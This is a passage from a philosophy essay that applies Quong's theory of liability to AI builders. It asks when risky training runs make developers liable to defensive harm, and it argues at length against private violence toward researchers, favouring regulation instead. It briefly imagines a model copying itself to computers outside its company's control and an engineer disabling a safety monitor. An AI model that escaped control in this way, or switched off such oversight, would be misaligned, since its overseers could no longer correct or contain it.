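| Someone else would create the same danger | They have no right against this builder | Never sound | Liable, since the claim would not justify the risk even if true | Liable |
| Building it keeps out a more dangerous rival | They keep their rights and face less danger overall | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
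| People have accepted the risk | They have waived a right | Not liable | Liable without blame | Liable |
| The people at risk are aggressors | They have forfeited a right | Not liable | Liable without blame | Liable |
| Some people's lives count for less | Their rights are weaker than normal | Never sound | Liable, since a moral mistake can't make the act permissible | Liable |

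## When risky work becomes a threat, and what liability would permit

A builder can meet the first two clauses of Quong's definition without being liable, because clause (c) also requires somebody to face a threat, or an apparent threat, to their rights. To meet a deadline, Petra started a training run with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. She wrongly imposed a risk on everyone, but it is less clear that she threatened anyone on the day she started the run.

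### The trip and the oncoming car

Frowe illustrates the difference with the Conscientious Driver case. The pedestrian may kill the driver to stop the car from hitting her, but not beforehand to prevent the trip, even though the trip exposes her to a small risk. Frowe presumes that Quong accepts this limit on the pedestrian's prerogative, and argues that people's rights should have a similar limit.

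She concedes that the difference is one of degree. Until the car hits the pedestrian, nobody can be sure that it will, so the pedestrian is averting a very high risk instead of a tiny one. Petra's run is much riskier than a drive to the cinema, but the chance of disaster is still only 1 percent. If posing a threat means that harm is almost certain unless someone intervenes, Petra doesn't pose one by starting the run.

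But clause (c) refers to a threat to *rights*, not to lives. On Quong's theory, people have a right that Petra not start the run, because they can reasonably demand that she wait three months. She threatens that right as soon as she is about to start, even if the run would have been harmless. On this reading she becomes liable earlier, but to much less harm, because a right not to be exposed to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is weaker than a right not to be killed.

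Quong's wording allows both readings, but the second fits ordinary practice better. The police may take a drunk driver's keys before he has hit anybody, and he has no legitimate complaint about missing his journey, but nobody may shoot him for starting the engine.

### When stopping the builder no longer helps

The pedestrian can see the car coming while there is still time to stop it, but an AI system may give no such warning. Cécile Fabre, another of Quong's critics, points out that attackers can't always call off an attack once they have begun it, for example after releasing a lethal poison. The same would be true of developers whose model has copied itself to outside computers.

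| Stage of the project | Evidence of danger | What stopping the builder would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a training run | Estimates and results from earlier models | It would prevent the risk |
| Training and testing | Results from the model itself | It would prevent most of the risk |
| Release, with the company still able to withdraw the model | The first harmful incidents | It would limit the harm |
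| Copies running beyond the company's control | Harm that anyone can see | Nothing, unless the builder can help to find or disable the copies |

Liability to defensive harm covers only harm that helps to defend someone. At the last stage, injuring the builder would defend nobody, however reckless he had been. He could still be liable to burdens that did help, such as having to reveal trade secrets to the people hunting the copies.

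Stopping a builder would therefore help in the early stages, when the danger is uncertain, but may be useless by the time the danger is certain. Van der Vossen (2016) describes a similar problem in *Uncertain Rights Against Defense*, where a hitman aims at his target and pulls the trigger, but the gun jams. If liability required an actual threat, as van der Vossen thinks it did in Quong's 2012 article, the target would have to wait to defend herself until the hitman had repaired his gun, when it might be too late. Worse, if she drew her own gun first, she would be threatening someone who wasn't liable, and the hitman could permissibly kill her.

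The phrase "apparent threat" in Quong's book seems to avoid this result, because the hitman appears to be attacking, but it doesn't help much with AI. The hitman has already tried to kill someone, whereas Petra has taken a risk that will probably harm nobody. The danger of waiting too long is a good reason to intervene early in AI projects, but the evidence at that stage supports only mild interventions.

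### Albert's Bluff

Quong defends including apparent threats in his account with a case he calls Albert's Bluff. Albert threatens Betty with an unloaded gun, and she believes the threat and shoots him dead. Quong argues that when Betty has to decide what to do, the facts might be identical to those of a real attack. Christie observes that Quong must be leaving out facts about Albert's intentions, but he agrees that letting people defend themselves against bluffs is a virtue of the account.

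An executive who threatened to release a lethal AI system unless a government paid him, when he had no such system, would be bluffing like Albert. An executive who told an interviewer that AI might kill everyone would not be making that kind of bluff, even if he was exaggerating to impress investors, because he would be frightening people about a technology without announcing that he was about to attack them.

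A harmless project can also look dangerous through no fault of its staff. If a rival forged test results showing that a company's model was about to escape, the staff would be like the twin who knocks on the resident's door. On Quong's account they would keep their rights, because they had done nothing to lose them. They would have a weaker case if they knew about the forgery and could easily publish the real results but chose to let people panic.

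Van der Vossen would disagree about the staff who knew nothing. He holds that people become liable when others have compelling evidence that they threaten someone's rights, so the innocent twin is liable to the resident's attack. A good enough forgery could therefore make innocent researchers liable too. Quong's view is more attractive here, since otherwise a person could lose the right to life because of someone else's lie. Even van der Vossen requires the defender's belief to be justified, so a general fear of AI wouldn't make any particular researcher liable.

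### One engineer among a thousand

Hundreds of people may work on a single AI system, and most of them make only a small difference to it. Quong's voter and Red Cross doctor also contribute only a little to any harm that follows. Quong thinks the responsibility account can avoid holding them liable only by making implausible claims about remote causes and degrees of responsibility. His own account doesn't need such claims, because voting and saving lives are justified even if everyone keeps their rights, so neither the voter nor the doctor satisfies clause (a).

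So Quong can't excuse an engineer merely because her contribution was small or because the harm came much later. We have to ask what could justify her act. Someone who cooks lunch for Petra's team is like the doctor, since she gives people what they would need whatever their job was. An engineer who has read the safety report and switches off a monitoring program so that the run can start on time satisfies clause (a). His contribution may be ten lines of code, but nothing in his evidence justifies it to the people at risk.

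The literature on "minimally responsible" threateners doesn't change this, because the phrase refers to how responsible a person is, not how much they contributed to the threat. Bazargan includes people who act under duress and people whose mental impairment makes it extremely hard to recognise what morality requires. The engineer who switched off the monitor isn't one of them, since he understood what he was doing and nobody forced him. A colleague who designed the entire training method but had excellent evidence that it was safe could have contributed far more to the danger while being far less responsible for it.

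How much danger the engineer's act added depends on what would have happened without him. If Petra's run would have started on schedule anyway, his act added almost nothing to its 8 million expected deaths. If nobody else could have done his job, his act added nearly all of them. Dividing the deaths equally would make each person responsible for 8,000 if 1,000 people worked on the run, but that figure doesn't measure what anyone's act did.

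An engineer isn't justified in doing a job just because someone else would have done it, for the same reason as in the case of the two gunmen. But if the company could replace him within days, removing him would protect nobody. He might then satisfy all three clauses and still not be liable to injury, because injuring him would not be part of defending anyone.

Halting the whole project, by contrast, would avert the danger, though each of the 1,000 employees might lose some income. Some of them, such as the cook, would not be liable to that loss. Imposing it on her could still be justified as the lesser evil, but she would have a claim to compensation that Petra would not have.

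### Necessity as a duty of rescue

Harm to a liable person must also be necessary. In Quong's example, Albert starts a murderous attack on Betty at a party, and she can either kill him or go home. Killing Albert would be proportionate, but most people think Betty should leave. According to Quong, even a wrongdoer keeps a right to be rescued from serious harm when the rescue would place little burden on others. Betty can rescue Albert from her own defensive force by leaving. If leaving would be a great burden to her, she has no duty to leave and may kill him.

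On this view, a regulator who could stop a dangerous training run by cutting off its computers would wrong the staff by injuring them instead, even if all of them were liable.

The duty to avoid a confrontation has limits. Quong imagines that a reliable source tells Betty that Albert will attack her if she goes to a party. Quong thinks she may go anyway and defend herself. Albert can't demand that she stay home to spare him, because only his own unjustified choice creates the danger. Likewise, a company that was recklessly building a dangerous system couldn't demand that the public protect itself by giving up the internet.

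Fabre finds this distinction unstable. Many attacks happen in stages, and Albert chooses at each stage whether to continue. If he can't demand that Betty stay at home, Fabre asks, how can he demand that Betty leave once he has thrown the first punch? Fabre also doubts that refraining from killing someone counts as rescuing him.

Fabre's discussion of blameless attackers matters more for AI. In her version of the party, Albert has never heard of Betty but will attack her because he thinks she is her identical twin, Carla, who has repeatedly attacked him and threatened to kill him. If Betty knows this and could easily stay away, Fabre thinks she wrongs Albert by going and killing him in self-defence. He would never attack her if he knew the truth, and Fabre also thinks people owe it to one another not to expose each other to the risk of doing something terrible by mistake. Quong's reason for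 letting Betty go to the party therefore works if Albert is culpable, but not if he is blameless and she knows about his mistake.

In Fabre's case there is no time to explain. Outsiders usually have much more time with an AI company. The researcher who started a dangerous medical trial because someone had forged the consent forms is liable on Quong's account. But anyone who knew about the forgery could tell her, and she would presumably stop the trial, so using force without telling her first would be unnecessary. Petra already knows the facts, so information alone wouldn't stop her. A regulator would need to order her to wait.

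Joseph and Pummer (2023), in *Rescue and Necessity*, agree that attackers keep a right to be rescued, but argue that the necessity requirement protects them more strongly than this right could. In their example, Albert is trying to murder someone while a trolley is about to sever three of Betty's limbs. The intended victim can stop Albert by pressing either of two buttons. One severs Albert's left arm and leaves Betty to the trolley. The other severs all four of Albert's limbs and, separately, moves Betty out of danger.

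Pressing the second button seems wrong, even though either choice leaves somebody to lose three limbs that the victim could have saved. If Albert had only a right to be rescued, his claim would be as strong as Betty's, and the victim could press either button. But Albert isn't responsible for the trolley, so he keeps a strong right not to suffer extra harm to save Betty from it.

The objection is persuasive, and it applies directly to AI. Suppose someone proposed penalizing one company's researchers more heavily than necessary because this would also frighten researchers elsewhere into stopping. The researchers elsewhere may pose a danger, but the people who would suffer the extra harm aren't responsible for it.

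Joseph and Pummer add that if distance weakens the duty to rescue, as some philosophers believe, Quong's account seems to imply that people may do more unnecessary harm to distant attackers than to nearby ones. That would be absurd for AI, since most people a system endangers live far from its builders.

### How much harm is proportionate

Quong thinks proportionate harm depends on the stringency of the right under threat, meaning roughly how important the right is. An attacker's degree of responsibility doesn't make his victim's right any weaker or stronger. Many philosophers who write about defensive force disagree with Quong, and hold that, other things being equal, a defender may do less harm to an attacker who is less responsible for the threat.

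Steinhoff (2016), in *Quong on Proportionality in Self-defense and the “Stringency Principle”*, quotes Quong's example of how to measure a right's stringency. Albert is about to break Betty's arm, which would cause her 30 units of harm. Suppose he would be justified in breaking it only to save someone else from more than 120 units. The stringency of Betty's right is then 120 units, and she may do up to that much harm to Albert to stop him. Quong's full version also takes into account the victim's moral status and whether the attacker harms her as a means or as a side effect.

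We can apply the same method to Petra's run, using invented figures. If death counts as 3,000 units of harm, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death counts as 3 units. If the right against that risk is four times as stringent as the harm, like Betty's right, it supports imposing up to 12 units of harm on Petra, which is less than half the harm of a broken arm. That might cover the loss of a bonus or a job, but not a serious injury.

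However, 8 billion people have the same right against Petra. If we added their claims together, proportionality would rule out almost nothing. The smaller figure fits Quong's approach better, because his principle deals with one right at a time and his theory of rights compares individual claims. But it would be unwise to rest the case against violence on proportionality. If someone's system were about to kill millions of people, killing that person to prevent it would not be excessive on any common view.

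Steinhoff thinks the method can't settle such questions. He asks why we should measure Betty's right by the harm Albert could spare someone else rather than the harm he could spare himself. If we used Albert's own case, people who think Betty may kill to protect a finger would rate her right to the finger higher, and the principle would reproduce the opinions they started with. The same objection applies to the figures for Petra, because they depend on a guess about how stringent a right against a small risk is.

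Steinhoff also notes that most Western legal systems expect defenders to be gentler with an attacker who has a full excuse than with one who is to blame. Quong's principle doesn't require this. Nadia, who didn't read the safety report, and Petra, who read and believed it, threaten the same right, so they are liable to equal harm. The researcher with the forged consent forms is liable to the same harm if her trial is equally dangerous.

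On Bazargan's *Complex Account*, by contrast, a person who bears only 10 percent of full responsibility for a harm is liable to at most 10 percent of that harm. Neither the careful driver nor the resident is liable to death, although the resident is liable to more harm than the driver because he attacked intentionally. Killing either of them may still be permissible as the lesser evil, because the victim isn't liable to any harm.

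Bazargan's view better explains why it seems harsh to treat the researcher with the forged forms the same way as Petra. But Quong can account for some of the difference through necessity. If we should accept greater burdens to spare a blameless attacker, as Fabre is inclined to think, then both women could be liable to the same maximum harm, but the researcher would have a stronger claim to be stopped in a gentler way. That would matter in most real cases, where there are several ways to intervene.

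### Defence against builders who are not liable

Suppose the careful researcher's medicine-designing system is about to release a virus that will kill one person, and the only way to stop it is to cut the laboratory's power, which will also trap the researcher in a sealed room without air. On Quong's account she isn't liable, because her evidence supported what she did. The person at risk may still cut the power, because he has an agent-relative prerogative to give his own life extra weight.

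In *The Scope of the Means Principle*, a paper on the book, Jonathan Parry explains how Quong limits this permission. The *means principle* forbids harming people in ways that use their bodies or property, unless they have consented or have a duty to bear the harm. Quong tests whether an act uses someone by asking whether it could have succeeded if that person and her property had been absent. Cutting the power would work just as well if the researcher were at home, so it doesn't use her. Killing a researcher to frighten others would use that researcher, because it couldn't succeed without a victim.

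On Quong's view, the researcher may resist, like the person falling from the cliff, but a passer-by has no prerogative to take either side. To intervene, the passer-by would need a lesser-evil justification, which he would have if the virus were going to kill a million people but not if one person would die either way.

If a system endangered the whole world, hardly anyone would be an outsider, but that wouldn't give everyone an unlimited prerogative to attack its builders. The prerogative has the same limit as the pedestrian's, who may stop the oncoming car but may not stop the driver from making the trip. It doesn't permit people to harm others because of a small or speculative danger, or when a harmless alternative would work. Public officials can't rely on it when they act to protect other people. Either the people they restrain must be liable or the officials must have a lesser-evil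 justification, though mild restrictions may require neither.

### Why this does not permit private violence

None of these arguments permits anyone to attack an AI researcher. The survey estimates concern the future of AI as a whole, so they are not good evidence that a particular person's work is about to kill anybody. Judging someone to be a threat requires much stronger evidence than a worrying probability. Someone who attacked a researcher because of these estimates would be relying, without adequate evidence, on the researcher having lost a right. If the researcher had not lost it, the attacker would be liable to defensive harm, and he couldn't claim to have made a reasonable mistake, as the resident can.

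Violence would also fail to remove the danger. Companies keep copies of their models and can hire new staff, and rival companies are doing similar work. An attack would probably make the industry more secretive and discredit people who want stricter rules, so it could easily increase the risk. The number of lives at stake doesn't make a tiny chance of success worth taking, because an attack that made things worse would endanger just as many lives.

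An attacker also couldn't tell who was liable. Outsiders rarely know which employees have seen a warning, objected to it, or stayed to make the system safer. Van der Vossen compares two cases with the same odds. In one, there is a 90 percent chance that a single man is liable. In the other, ninety people in a group of a hundred are certainly about to commit murder. He thinks that even if killing the single man would be justified, killing someone at random from the hundred would clearly be wrong. An attack on an AI company's staff would be like the second case, but with far weaker evidence that anyone there was liable.

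Less harmful methods are also available. Governments can require licences, outside audits and limits on computing power, and courts can order a company to stop. Employees can refuse to take part or report what they know. Companies can also halt their own work, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with some of their training in 2026. These methods may be slow and sometimes fail, but their failure wouldn't make violence effective.

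Letting people judge their own cases is also risky in general. As Bazargan reports, the philosopher David Rodin points out that people who use defensive force usually have a personal stake in the outcome, little time to think and incomplete information. He thinks it is therefore often more just to settle matters afterwards, when others can decide who was liable. A later judgement isn't enough when the victim would be dead, which is why the law allows self-defence against a murderer. But the dangers of AI have been debated publicly for years, so there is time for independent judgement, and frightened individuals have no good claim to replace it with their own.

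### Lost income, stopped projects and imposed controls

The harms builders might realistically suffer are much milder than those in philosophers' examples. A regulator could delay a training run, close a project, restrict access to a model or install inspectors. Researchers might lose a bonus, a job or control over their work. If Petra's run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing each person on Earth, making her wait three months would be plainly proportionate. It would also stop the danger without hurting anybody.

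Most such measures don't require anyone to be liable. Careful drivers must pass a test and obey speed limits, although they have done nothing to lose their rights. Similarly, people whom a system might harm could reasonably demand that the careful researcher let outsiders inspect it, because an inspection is a small burden compared with the danger it might reveal. She would have no right against the inspection in the first place.

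Liability matters more when the burden is heavy. If a government closed the careful researcher's project because of a danger her evidence could not have revealed, she could fairly ask for compensation, since she would be bearing a large burden to protect everyone else. Petra could not fairly ask for it if the government stopped her run, because she had no justification for starting it. Liability could also affect who should pay for the new safeguards. It would be reasonable to charge people who had ignored a warning before asking taxpayers to contribute.
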